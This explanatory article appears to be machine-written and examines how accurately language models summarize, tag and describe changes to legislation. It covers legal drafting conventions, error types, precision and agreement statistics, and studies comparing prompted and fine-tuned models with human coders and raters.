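# How reliably language models summarize and classify legislation

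## The three tasks and what counts as an error

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Legislatures, researchers and organizations that track policy use them on laws and draft laws, mainly for three tasks. The first is to summarize a bill in ordinary language. The second is to attach subject tags, such as "privacy" or "elections", so that people can find or count the laws on a subject. The third is to work out what a bill changes in an older law. This can mean describing the difference in a sentence or two, or it can mean consolidation, which is applying the bill's instructions to the older law to produce its full current text.

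Judging the results takes some knowledge of how laws work. A summary can be accurate in nearly every word and still misstate the law's effect, because that effect often depends on a single verb or on a definition in another document.

### How a law is built

A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It becomes an act, or statute, once the legislature has passed it and any further step, such as a president's signature or royal assent, is complete. The basic unit is the numbered section. Attorneys who draft bills for the US House of Representatives usually start from the standard order in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026): the general rule, exceptions, special rules, transitional rules, definitions, the effective date and any authorization of spending. A reader who stops after the general rule gets the main message but misses whom the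 rule leaves out.

Small words in legislation have fixed meanings. "Shall" (in many jurisdictions "must") creates a duty, "may" gives permission, and "may not" prohibits. A term defined with "means" covers only the items listed, while one defined with "includes" may cover more. Courts follow a statutory definition even when it differs from the everyday meaning. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide for congressional staff, describes the case of an employee who reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, defined a whistleblower as a person who reports to the Commission, so the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the employee could not use the act's remedy against retaliation.

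Only the operative text of a statute, the text that has practical effect, is law in this sense. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA, a public collection of AI-related laws and policies, gives tables of contents and explanatory preambles as examples of non-operative text, which AGORA's annotators ignore when they assign tags. Legislative findings and statements of purpose also impose no duties, although a court may consult them when it interprets a law or decides whether it is constitutional. They are a tempting source for a summary because they are the most readable part of a bill. The House drafting office discourages purpose statements that merely summarize the bill, because any difference between the statement and the operative text may have effects that are hard to foresee.

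Some provisions set when a law takes effect or ends. A US federal law takes effect on enactment unless Congress specifies a different date, a delay or a condition. One 2009 bill on nuclear disarmament was to take effect only when the President certified that every foreign country with nuclear weapons had comparable legal requirements in force. A sunset provision ends a law at a set time. In the United Kingdom, a separate instrument called a Commencement Order may bring a provision into force long after the act has passed. The official legislation website's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* uses the word "prospective" for text that is not yet in force.

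Some bills are freestanding and set out their own rules. Others amend an existing law with instructions such as "replace these words with those". Drafters in Washington describe the new words that will join the old statute as "inside the quotes" and the material that stays in the bill as "outside the quotes". The phrase "this Act" means the older statute when it appears inside the quotes and normally means the bill when it appears outside them. The older statute's definitions and enforcement provisions also apply to the words inside the quotes, even if those provisions don't appear in the bill.

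A law can also change another law without altering its wording, so comparing the old and new text will not reveal the change. The Congressional Research Service (2008) warns that bills that neither insert nor strike out words may still supplement or supersede current law. Editors of the UK website add notes where a later provision modifies, extends or restricts an earlier one but gives no authority to alter its text.

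Omnibus bills deal with many matters at once, which makes it unclear what counts as one document. In 2017, Canada's House of Commons defined them as government bills that repeal, amend or enact more than one act without a common element connecting the provisions, or that link unrelated matters. *Omnibus Bills* (Barnes and Bédard, 2022) includes among its Canadian examples a criminal law bill from the late 1960s that covered abortion, homosexuality and gun control. A single set of tags for a whole bill may be correct but of little use, so AGORA's staff split large packages, such as the annual US defense authorization act, into separate documents. A two-sentence summary has to leave out almost everything, so an evaluator counting omissions must first decide which provisions it should contain.

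### One clause, three answers

Suppose that a Data Brokers Act is in force and that its section 8 is as follows (this act and the amendment to it are inventions):

> The Commissioner must each year inspect any data broker that holds records on more than 10,000 residents.

A new bill contains this clause:

> In section 8 of the Data Brokers Act, replace "must" with "may" and "10,000" with "50,000". This section takes effect on 1 July 2027.

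The clause contains neither the word "inspect" nor the word "Commissioner". Only the two texts together show what is going on.

A correct summary would read, "From 1 July 2027, the Commissioner may inspect large data brokers each year but no longer has to, and the rule covers only brokers with records on more than 50,000 residents, up from 10,000."

The correct tags depend on the codebook, the written definitions and rules by which coders assign them. If the codebook includes "data privacy", "government inspection" and "criminal penalties", and coders must read an amendment together with the law it amends, the clause should be tagged "data privacy" and "government inspection". "Criminal penalties" does not apply because neither text creates an offence. AGORA's annotators, however, tag each segment of a document on its own, without its cross-references or the definitions of its terms. "Government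 inspection" would be hard to justify under such a rule, so a model that assigned it after correctly interpreting the clause in light of the amended law could be marked wrong. The two tags would also fit a bill that made the opposite change, from "may" to "must", because they record the subject of a law and not its direction.

A correct statement of the change would be that section 8 changes from a duty to inspect to a power to inspect, and that its threshold rises from more than 10,000 residents to more than 50,000, so it no longer covers brokers with 10,001 to 50,000. The consolidated text is the old sentence with "may" and "50,000" substituted, and it does not become the current text until 1 July 2027.

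Outputs can go wrong in three ways. An **omission** leaves out something that has legal effect: "From 1 July 2027 the threshold for annual inspections of data brokers rises from 10,000 residents to 50,000." This is true but doesn't mention that inspections have become optional. A **fabrication** states something that is not in the source, such as "Brokers that refuse an inspection face a fine." A fine would be plausible in a law of this kind, so the error is easy to miss. A **distortion** reports a provision but changes its legal effect: "From 1 July 2027 the Commissioner must each year inspect any data broker that holds records on more than 50,000 residents." The section, date and number are right, but the output keeps a duty that the clause abolished.

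An omission and a distortion may leave a reader with the same false belief, but an evaluator who looks only for false statements will catch only the distortion. It therefore matters which kinds of error a study counts.

### Why legal effect matters more than length

The distorted sentence differs from a correct one by a single word, so it would get a nearly perfect text-similarity score, which measures how much wording two texts share. A summary that left out three pages of findings would score lower, although the omission usually wouldn't change anyone's rights or duties.

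Court cases can depend on small details in a statute. A US immigration statute required the government to serve "a notice to appear" on people it sought to remove from the country. Once served, the notice ended the period that counted towards the ten years of continuous presence a person needs before asking for a certain kind of relief. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, partly because of the word "a", that the government had to send one complete document rather than spread the information over several. Killion also discusses *Burgess v. United States*, which concerned an amendment that Congress had placed under the heading of "conforming amendments", normally used for minor technical changes. The amendment redefined a "felony drug offense" as one punishable by more than a year in prison. The defendant's earlier conviction was a misdemeanor under state law but carried a possible sentence of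 more than a year, and the Court held that it counted towards a longer mandatory sentence. A summary that skipped the conforming amendments would have omitted the provision that decided the case.

A common error in summarizing US bills is to treat an "authorization of appropriations" as funding. An authorization sets a ceiling on later funding, or limits the years for which Congress may provide it, but does not itself release any money. If a bill authorizes $50 million, the summary "The bill provides $50 million" is a distortion, even though it looks like a harmless paraphrase.

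The useful category is therefore the **consequential error**, which changes whom the law binds, to what, how much, when or with what penalty, or changes a policy finding. An error can change a policy finding without misleading any individual reader, by making a count or comparison wrong. If a researcher counts the bills that impose inspection duties, the distortion above makes the count one too high. Calling the Commissioner "the regulator", by contrast, is a flaw of wording with no consequence. Many errors fall in between. A wrong section number, for example, is trivial in a press summary but serious in a consolidation.

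### Reading a text and recalling it

A request that includes the text of the law, such as "Summarize the following bill", tests how well a model reads. A request without the text, such as "What does section 8 of the Data Brokers Act require?", tests what the model retained from its training. With the text supplied, a model may overlook an exception deep in a long bill or lose track of which act "this Act" refers to. Without it, a model may fail because its training data predates the latest amendment, rarely includes the statute, or mixes it with similar statutes from other places. A model that invents provisions from memory may still summarize a supplied bill well, and one that can reproduce a famous statute may misread an unfamiliar one, so failure rates on one kind of task are no guide to the other.

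Summarizing an amending act can test recall as well as reading. If the request contains the clause about "must" and "10,000" but not the original section 8, the model can describe the change only from memory or by guessing. A fair test of reading includes both the amendment and the law it amends.

Many systems search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model may then read the wrong version of a document. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) explains that successive versions are so alike that an ordinary search gives them similar scores, and naming a version in the question does little to separate them. The paper also distinguishes explicit changes, which some passage in the collection states outright, from implicit ones, which appear only when someone compares two versions. In the invented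 example, the old and new section 8 would both match a question about inspections, but neither states that inspections used to be compulsory and no longer are.

Official sources differ in how current they are. In the United States, the separately printed version of each new law (the slip law) is not updated when the law is later amended. The United States Code incorporates later amendments, but it often splits a law up and renumbers its sections. The UK website's editors aim to apply amendments within three months of their taking effect, and they list those still outstanding. Where an amendment applies only in Wales, they keep two versions of the provision side by side. A model can summarize an outdated text faithfully and still misstate the current law. A study should attribute that error to the person or system that chose the text, rather than count it as a misreading.

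### Scoring tags

Tags are easier to score than summaries, because for every document and every tag the answer is yes or no. Evaluators compare the model's answers with a reference coding, usually labels from human coders. Let TP be the number of documents that rightly received the tag (true positives), FP the number that received it wrongly (false positives), and FN the number that should have received it and did not (false negatives). Then:

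precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. If 10 bills in a collection concern inspections and a model tags 8 bills, 6 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67.

F1 weighs false alarms and misses equally, which may not suit the purpose. A company that needs to find every bill affecting it, for example, will tolerate false alarms and care more about the bills the model missed. When there are dozens of tags, a study may compute F1 for each tag and average the scores, so that a rare tag counts as much as a common one. Or it may pool all the decisions before computing F1, so that common tags dominate. A model that does well on a common tag such as "privacy" but badly on a rare,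 important one will look better under pooling.

### When two coders mostly say no

The reference coding comes from people, and people disagree. Two statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, measure agreement between coders after a correction for chance. They are easiest to interpret when neither coder has seen the other's labels (independent double coding), because in validation, where the second person reviews the first person's work, the first set of labels can influence the second. Both statistics have the same outer form:

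coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of documents on which the coders agree, and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance. They differ only in Pe. For a yes-or-no tag, let a and b be the shares of documents to which coders A and B say yes, and let π be the average of a and b:

kappa: Pe = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

AC1: Pe = 2 × π × (1 − π)

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement as if each coder assigned labels at random, at his or her own usual rate. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the statistician Gwet objected that this term can range from 0 to 1, although chance agreement should not exceed 0.5. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the chance-agreement term in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5.

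Rare tags drive the two apart. Take 100 documents and one tag:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A says no** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The coders agree on 94 documents, so Po is 0.94. For kappa, Pe is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. For AC1, Pe is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.845 / 0.905, or about 0.93. Positive agreement uses only the yes labels. It is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both coders, which here is 4 / 10, or 40%. The F1 of either coder, with the other as the reference, is also 40%.

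The 94% agreement is misleading because almost all of it comes from documents where there was nothing to find. A program that always answered "no" would agree with coder A on 95 documents, one more than coder B does, but its recall would be zero.

A kappa of exactly 0 would expose that program. But readers can't tell from a kappa of 0.37 whether the coders were careless or the tag was rare. If the coders had the same six disagreements on a common tag, and otherwise agreed on 47 yeses and 47 noes, kappa would be 0.88. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls kappa's behaviour with rare conditions the "kappa paradox".

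AC1 avoids the paradox, but it gives so much credit for shared noes that the program that always answers "no" would score about 0.95 against coder A, slightly higher than the human coder. Coders can therefore reach an AC1 of 0.93 on a rare tag while seldom agreeing on where the tag belongs. The familiar scale for kappa, on which 0.37 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", is inappropriate for AC1, according to the radiology article.

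Positive agreement comes closest to what a user of the tag wants to know, but it leaves out the 92 documents that both coders marked no, and here it rests on only eight. If the coders had agreed on yes for one of the six disputed documents, it would have risen from 40% to 55%. Like all the other agreement figures, it also does not establish that the labels are correct, as *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* points out. For example, both coders could mistake "may" for a duty.

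## Comparisons of machine labels with expert coding

The most direct test of a model's labeling is to give it texts that experts have already coded and count how often its labels match theirs. Such a test can cover thousands of texts, but every disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the experts were wrong.

For legislation, most of this work relies on the Comparative Agendas Project, an international research network that codes political documents by subject so that scholars can track what governments focus on. Its codebook has 21 major topics, such as health, defense and macroeconomics, and more than 200 subtopics. Coders assign each document only one major topic, based on what they consider its main subject. The project's collection of US congressional bills and resolutions contains more than half a million items dating back to 1947. This collection has an extra category for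 private bills, which help a named person, such as by granting residency or settling a claim against the government. The coders aimed to agree on the major topic 90% of the time.

In these tests the models saw only a bill's title or a short description. A title can be as bare as "To amend the Federal Credit Union Act". The scores therefore measure how well a model names a bill's subject, not whether it could work out the bill's legal effect.

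### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*Multiclass Classification of Policy Documents with Large Language Models* (Gunes and Florczak, 2023) reports an early test of the March 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 11,300 bill titles. GPT-3.5 also labelled 11,011 descriptions of congressional hearings. Neither model had special training for the task, and each worked from a written prompt containing the topics and instructions.

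The study scored the results under three scenarios, each requiring more human work than the last. When researchers accepted every label, GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the bills and 59% of the hearings, and GPT-4 on 69% of the bills. In the second scenario, people label the texts for which the model invented a topic or ignored the requested format. For example, GPT-3.5 answered "veterans affairs" and "tax policy", which are not major topics. On the remaining texts, its accuracy was 67% for bills and 64% for hearings. GPT-4 made no such errors, so its score did not change.

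The highest figure, 83%, comes from a scenario in which researchers keep a label only if both models chose it. The models agreed on 7,291 titles, about 65% of the sample, and people would have to code the other 4,009. The 83% is thus the accuracy on the easier titles. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 was right on only about 44% of the titles where the models disagreed, so disagreement was a good warning sign. Agreement was less informative, since about 1,240 of the shared labels were wrong, and nobody would check them under this procedure. If people coded the other 4,009 titles perfectly, the full set would be about 89% accurate.

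The errors clustered in certain topics. Even among the titles on which the models agreed, they correctly identified only 39% of defense bills and 27% of international affairs bills. When GPT-4 labelled a bill "immigration", it was right 28% of the time, against 85% for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 would have served a scholar of immigration better despite its lower overall score. Private bills are a likely source of GPT-4's mistaken immigration labels, since many of them concern one person's immigration status and GPT-4 failed to recognize 15% of them.

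However, the two models were tested under different conditions. GPT-3.5 received one title at a time with a full description of each topic. GPT-4, which cost 15 times as much to use, received 100 titles at a time with only the topic names, some notes and three examples.

### What the wording of the prompt changes

*Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) examined the effect of the prompt more systematically. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both already old when the paper appeared in March 2026. It varied three elements of the prompt: descriptions of the topics, notes on awkward cases, and a few sample titles for each topic. The models tended to classify abortion under health, so one note explained that the codebook puts it under civil rights. The study tried all eight combinations of these elements and sent 1, 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 titles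 per request.

Accuracy ranged from 64% to 78%, and most of the improvement came from adding topic descriptions to the prompt. With one title per request and only the topic names, GPT-4o had a weighted F1 (the average of the topics' F1 scores, with larger topics counting for more) of 0.70. Descriptions raised this to 0.75, and descriptions, notes and sample titles together raised it to 0.76. Sample titles alone made almost no difference. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.77, with descriptions alone and ten titles per request. Gemini's highest score was 0.78, with descriptions and notes but no sample titles.

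Extra context sometimes lowered accuracy. On batches of 1,000 titles, Gemini's accuracy fell from 72% with only the topic names to 64% with descriptions added. Much of that drop came from private bills, the easiest category. Gemini's recall on them was 77% in the large batch and 97% when it saw one title at a time.

The notes changed the results for individual topics far more than the averages. One note placed veterans' affairs under defense, and GPT-4o found 80% of the defense bills with the notes, compared with 49% without them. Another note put interstate highways under public lands, although the description taken from the codebook lists highway construction under transportation. GPT-4o's recall for transportation fell from 72% to 55% with the notes, probably because of the one on highways. A mistake in a prompt, like one in a codebook, can affect every bill of a certain kind.

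An average score may hide large errors on a single topic, such as macroeconomics. In batches of 1,000, GPT-4o found about three-quarters of the macroeconomics bills when given only the topic names, but 16% when also given sample titles. Both sample titles for that topic concerned federal spending limits, which may have made the model interpret it too narrowly. The weighted F1 across all topics barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70, but a count of macroeconomics bills would have been about 80% too high without the samples and almost 80% too low with them.

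Some topics are also harder to classify than others, whatever the prompt. In Gemini's best run, F1 was 0.98 for private bills, 0.87 for foreign trade and 0.84 for immigration, but 0.56 for housing and 0.54 for macroeconomics. For culture, which accounts for less than 1% of bills, F1 was zero in every run of both models. The easy topics have distinctive phrases. Private bills usually begin "For the relief of", and trade bills often mention a duty or tariff. Several difficult topics are broad. Domestic commerce includes banking, bankruptcy, patents, disaster relief and sports, and housing includes urban and rural development.

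### Classifiers trained on coded bills

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, adjusting it on a large set of texts that people have already coded. Sebők, Máté and colleagues did this in *Leveraging Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Policy Topic Classification* (2024), using XLM-RoBERTa, a small, freely available model, and 2.66 million coded texts in nine languages. They set aside a fifth of the texts for testing. A single model trained on all the remaining texts had a weighted F1 of 0.59 on the English texts, while a model trained only on English legislative documents reached 0.90. The equivalent models for seven other languages scored between 0.81 (Italian) and 0.93 (Portuguese).

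*Measuring the Policy Content of Congressional and American State Legislation* (Dee and Garlick, 2025) combines three fine-tuned models with a small network that learned which model to rely on for each topic. The ensemble, trained on 85% of the hand-coded congressional bills, had an F1 of 0.90 on 46,062 others. Private bills, which made up more than a sixth of the test set, raised the score because the ensemble recognized nearly all of them. Without them, the F1 would be about 0.88.

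The table compares F1 scores for nine of the categories. The last column shows how often human coders assigned conflicting topics to identical titles.

| Topic | GPT-4, Gunes and Florczak | Gemini 2.0 Flash (best run), Gunes and colleagues | Fine-tuned ensemble, Dee and Garlick | Human inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bills | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.7% |
| Foreign trade | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 8.4% |
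| Health | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 9.0% |
| Defense | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 10.2% |
| Domestic commerce | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 13.7% |
| Housing | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 15.9% |
| International affairs | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Macroeconomics | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 21.5% |
| Culture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 22.9% |

The samples differ, so small gaps between columns mean little. The large gap between the ensemble and the prompted models is real, but it doesn't show that the ensemble understands bills better, because the ensemble was trained on many decisions by the same coders. From these it could learn that abortion counts as civil rights, along with any habits the coders never wrote down. A prompted model has only the conventions stated in its prompt. The task also depends heavily on vocabulary. A 2008 system by Hillard and colleagues that ignored word order reached 89% accuracy on congressional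 bills, compared with 91.2% for the ensemble in a matching test.

A model fine-tuned on one legislature's bills may be less accurate on another's. A version trained only on Congress did worse on Pennsylvania's bills, so Dee and Garlick trained a new one on both and got F1 scores of 0.87 for Congress and 0.89 for Pennsylvania. They then used it to label about 1.6 million documents from all 50 states. Few other states had hand-coded bills to test it on, so the accuracy of the labels in most states is extrapolated from Pennsylvania. In Illinois, they compared the topics with the committees that received the bills and found a sensible but loose fit.

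### Is the codebook to blame?

Dee and Garlick conclude that the ensemble and the human coders disagreed mainly because the codebook's logic is inconsistent, and less because of random error. If they are right, many of the ensemble's apparent mistakes are defensible choices between overlapping topics.

Their main evidence comes from repeated titles. The same title often appears on several bills, and coders classified each bill, so conflicting topics for one title show inconsistent coding. The ensemble's F1 was lower on topics where coders contradicted each other more often (correlation −0.93). Without the extreme cases, private bills and culture, the correlation is still about −0.89.

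The ensemble also assigned 207 of 212 subtopics to the right major topic when given the codebook's own descriptions of them. Its one confident mistake was to place "tax administration, enforcement, and auditing" under macroeconomics. The codebook puts that subtopic under government operations, but a careful person could easily make the same choice because the codebook also has a macroeconomics subtopic that includes tax enforcement.

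This is good evidence that overlaps in the codebook determine which topics get confused, but weaker evidence about how often coders get topics wrong, because the rate of inconsistency changed greatly over time. It averaged 14.5% across topics for bills up to 1972, which a team at the University of Colorado coded, and 7.0% for bills from the next 13 Congresses, which a team at the University of Washington coded. For bills from 1999 onwards it was 23.6%. The codebook evolved during this time, but its overlaps can hardly explain why the rate halved and then more than tripled.

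Private bills can nearly always be identified by their titles, and in the two earlier periods coders were inconsistent on only 1% of them. In the latest period the rate was 11%. By then an older machine-learning system was helping to label most bills, so the way people and software produced the labels seems to have mattered at least as much as the codebook. Almost a fifth of the reference labels were therefore produced partly by software, and a new model that matches them may be repeating the older system's errors.

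Errors in the reference labels limit what a model's score can show about its accuracy. Suppose that 10% of the reference labels are wrong and that a model disagrees with the reference on 10% of bills. If the model disagrees only where the reference is wrong, and corrects each error, it is right every time. If it reproduces every wrong label and makes separate mistakes on another 10% of bills, it is right only 80% of the time. Someone has to read the disputed bills to find out which case is closer to the truth. Even a newer model that classified every bill correctly would score only 90% on such a test, the same as the ensemble's overall F1.

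Sebők and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in Hungarian newspaper articles, which they coded with the same topics. When they removed 21,450 articles from the years in which coders had agreed least, the weighted F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.69 despite the smaller training set. The removal probably took unreliable labels out of the test set as well, so better learning may account for only part of the gain.

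### Had the models seen the answers?

The bill titles and their topic codes are both public, and the companies that make large commercial models rarely disclose their training data. Gunes and Florczak thought it fairly likely that GPT's training data included the congressional material, but they could not check. Training on the titles alone would help a model little, but a model trained on the titles with their codes could reproduce memorized codes instead of classifying the titles, and would then do worse on new bills than its score suggests.

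In a second task in the later study by Gunes and colleagues, the models judged whether survey answers were emotional or neutral. People labelled those answers after the models' training ended, so the models could not have recalled the labels. Gunes and colleagues gave no such assurance for the bills. Testing models on bills that people coded after the training data was collected would address this problem.

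Fine-tuned models have a similar problem, because a test bill may closely resemble a training bill. Dee and Garlick put bills with the same title together, in either the training data or the test data. But they counted titles as the same only if they matched exactly, and Congress often considers a proposal in both chambers under slightly different titles. In one Congress, a House bill was titled "To establish a national Albert Einstein Teacher Fellowship Program" and its Senate counterpart began "A bill to establish". If the split followed the exact-match rule, one could have been in the training data and the other in the test data. The score of 0.90 may therefore be somewhat too high.

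### Repeated runs

A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time. Sebők and colleagues switch off the random elements used in training before their system labels anything, and they consider this consistency an advantage over human coders. Consistent labels can still be inaccurate, since the system repeats wrong labels as reliably as correct ones.

Commercial chat models are less predictable. They have a setting called temperature that controls how random the output is, and researchers usually set it to zero. In 2023 Gunes and Florczak described the results at zero as nearly identical from run to run. The 2026 study found that zero did not guarantee identical output, and that the amount of variation depended on the model and the prompt. But that evidence comes from the survey answers, so it doesn't establish how often the topic assigned to a bill would change.

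Two runs can be equally accurate and still label many titles differently. If each is 77% accurate, they could disagree on as many as 46% of the titles if they made their mistakes on different ones. Researchers who label bills over several months can check for such disagreement by rerunning a fixed sample and comparing the labels one by one. They also need to keep the batch size constant, because with the same topic descriptions, GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 0.77 in batches of 10 and 0.74 in batches of 500.

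### Several tags per document

The Comparative Agendas Project allows only one topic per bill to make trends over time easier to compare. This rule creates some artificial errors. Dee and Garlick describe an Illinois bill on driving farm vehicles between a farm and nearby land, for which the ensemble was uncertain between agriculture and transportation. Only one of those answers can be correct under the rule, although a scheme with several tags per document could accept both.

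When a document can have several tags, a model can miss one tag without adding another, or add too many. Precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, suffers most for rare tags. If a tag belongs on 10 of 1,000 documents, a model might find 9 of the 10 but also put the tag on 2% of the other documents, which is about 20. Only 9 of its 29 positive labels would be correct, a precision of 31%. If the tag belonged on 300 documents and the model had the same error rates, precision would be 95%.

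Researchers from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this kind of tagging on the laws and policies in AGORA, which human annotators had already tagged by theme. According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used it to classify more than 950 documents by features such as the AI risks they cover and the economic sectors they affect. CSET's announcement of the pilot doesn't report how often the models agreed with the reviewers or how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

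Six documents can be enough to reject a model that doesn't follow instructions, or to find definitions that reviewers interpret differently. They may also reveal large differences between models, because each document requires many separate decisions. But they are too few to establish an error rate for the whole collection. A model that makes a serious mistake in a quarter of all documents would have about an 18% chance of making no serious mistakes in six chosen at random. When five models are compared on such a small test, part of the top model's lead may also be due to luck.

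A sample of six documents may include none that should have a rare tag, and then the comparison cannot show whether a model would recognize the tag. If a tag belongs on 5% of the collection, there is a 74% chance that six randomly chosen documents will include none that should have it.

In the pilot's preliminary results, the risks with the least coverage were AI welfare and rights, interactions among AI systems, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Lawmakers may have neglected these subjects, but the counts would also be low if the model often failed to recognize them. To distinguish these explanations, reviewers would have to look for missed cases among the documents the model left untagged.

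## Ratings of machine-written summaries

Researchers have three ways of scoring machine-written summaries of bills. A program can count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, though two good summaries of the same bill may have few words in common. Experts can rate the summary, or another language model, known as an LLM judge, can rate it. Counting words costs almost nothing, experts are slow and expensive, and LLM judges fall somewhere in between.

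Omissions are a problem for all of these ratings. A reader can often catch a false statement by looking up the provision it describes, but to notice an omission, the reader has to know the whole bill or have a full list of its important provisions.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the usual word-overlap measure, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. Recall is the share of the reference summary's words that the machine summary also contains, and precision is the share of the machine summary's words that appear in the reference.

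Suppose the reference summary is "The Commissioner may inspect brokers each year". The sentence "The Commissioner must inspect brokers each year" turns a power into a duty, but it shares six of its seven words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision and recall are both 0.86. "Annual inspections become optional for the regulator" is correct, but it shares only the word "the" and scores 0.14 on both measures. The ROUGE-2 scores are 0.67 for the wrong sentence and zero for the correct one.

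An omission lowers ROUGE recall only in proportion to the number of missing words, so leaving out "except hospitals" lowers the score less than leaving out the full name of a federal agency.

A wrong figure may change only one word of a summary. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (2024) gives an example from a summary of a UK Supreme Court judgment. An older model, Davinci, wrote "4.5m" for an amount of $2.5 million, possibly because the judgment also mentioned a "Clause 4.5". Another summary cited a section of the US Securities Act of 1933 that does not appear in the judgment. Bills are as full of amounts and section numbers as court judgments are.

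The standard test for bill summaries is *BillSum* (2019), a collection of US congressional and California bills with reference summaries. It predates today's chat models, and the methods in the original paper summarized each bill by copying sentences from it. On the congressional bills, one of the best methods had a ROUGE-1 precision of 35% and a recall of 57%. A method that chose sentences by consulting the reference summary, which gives a rough ceiling for copying, scored only 41% and 58%, so a recall of 57% doesn't mean that a summary covered 57% of what mattered in the bill. The methods also always produced about 2,000 characters, even when a shorter summary might have been enough, which favored recall over precision.

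### French drafters as raters

Members of the French parliament can propose thousands of amendments to a single bill. Civil servants write a short factual summary of each one for the briefing notes that ministers use in the debate. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name that the French government built to write these summaries.

The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a freely available model from Meta, on 15,397 amendments and the summaries civil servants had written for them. The amendments came from 2023 bills on subjects such as the budget, military spending and green industry. The team left out amendments whose summaries were missing or poor. It trained two versions, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

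Ten experienced drafters of tax law then rated, on a scale of 0 to 10, summaries of 30 amendments without being told which came from people and which from models. The team converted the averages to a 20-point scale. For comparison, the drafters also rated summaries that they and their colleagues had written over the previous year.

| Source of the summaries | Mean rating out of 20 | Standard deviation |
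|---|---|---|
| Human drafters | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 70B, with sample summaries in the prompt | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement 13B | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaMandement 7B | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 70B, without samples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| mT5 (older model) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| T5 (older model) | 1.0 | 3.4 |

LLaMandement came close to the human drafters, but so did the ordinary LLaMA 70B with only a few sample summaries in its prompt. The main benefit of fine-tuning was that a small model could do about as well as one five times its size.

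It is unclear whether the 1.4-point lead of human-written summaries over LLaMandement's is real. Ten drafters and 30 amendments could yield up to 300 ratings for each method, and if all were independent, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. But drafters tend to give the same summary similar marks. If the ratings carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 1.6 points. The drafters may also have recognized and favored some of their own work.

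Some summaries were rated much lower than the averages suggest. On a scale with a maximum of 20, ratings with a mean of 15.1 and a standard deviation of 6.8 must include at least one below 6. The same arithmetic shows that at least one human-written summary scored below 9. The ratings don't show what was wrong with these summaries, because a drafter could give a 4 for either a clumsy phrase or a missing tax rate.

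One of the paper's examples shows how easily a short summary can omit something. An October 2023 amendment on a tax exemption for employees who cycle to work or share a car raised three amounts, from €500 to €600, €200 to €300, and €800 to €1,000. It also created an additional tobacco tax to make up for the lost revenue. The amendment's explanatory note covers only the rise to €1,000. The team prompted LLaMA 70B for one-sentence summaries, and a sentence based on that note would be true but omit two of the three increases and the new tax.

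The French public finance directorate used AI summaries while working on the 2024 finance bill, which drew about 5,400 amendments at its first reading. The team also published LLaMandement's summaries from the bill's first reading in the Senate. Simpler programs did other tasks, such as automatically assigning 94% of the amendments to an office. Gesnouin and colleagues call the use of AI summaries on the bill successful, but the drafters' ratings cover only the 30 selected amendments.

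### A judge model and 4,506 bills

Researchers still use the BillSum collection, but an LLM judge can now score the summaries. In August 2026, Chen, Parker and colleagues used BillSum in *Thomson* to compare new models from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, with models from other developers. The test covered 3,269 congressional bills and 1,237 California bills. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the reference summary and scored it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination (fabrication).

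The table gives each model's overall score on four summarization tasks. Two of the tasks use bills, which make up 82% of the texts. The other two use court documents and involve stating in one sentence why someone filed a lawsuit and listing the facts a court relied on.

| Model | Group in the study | Summarization score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Large | 90.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Large | 90.0 |
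| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large | 89.4 |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | Small | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Small | 89.4 |
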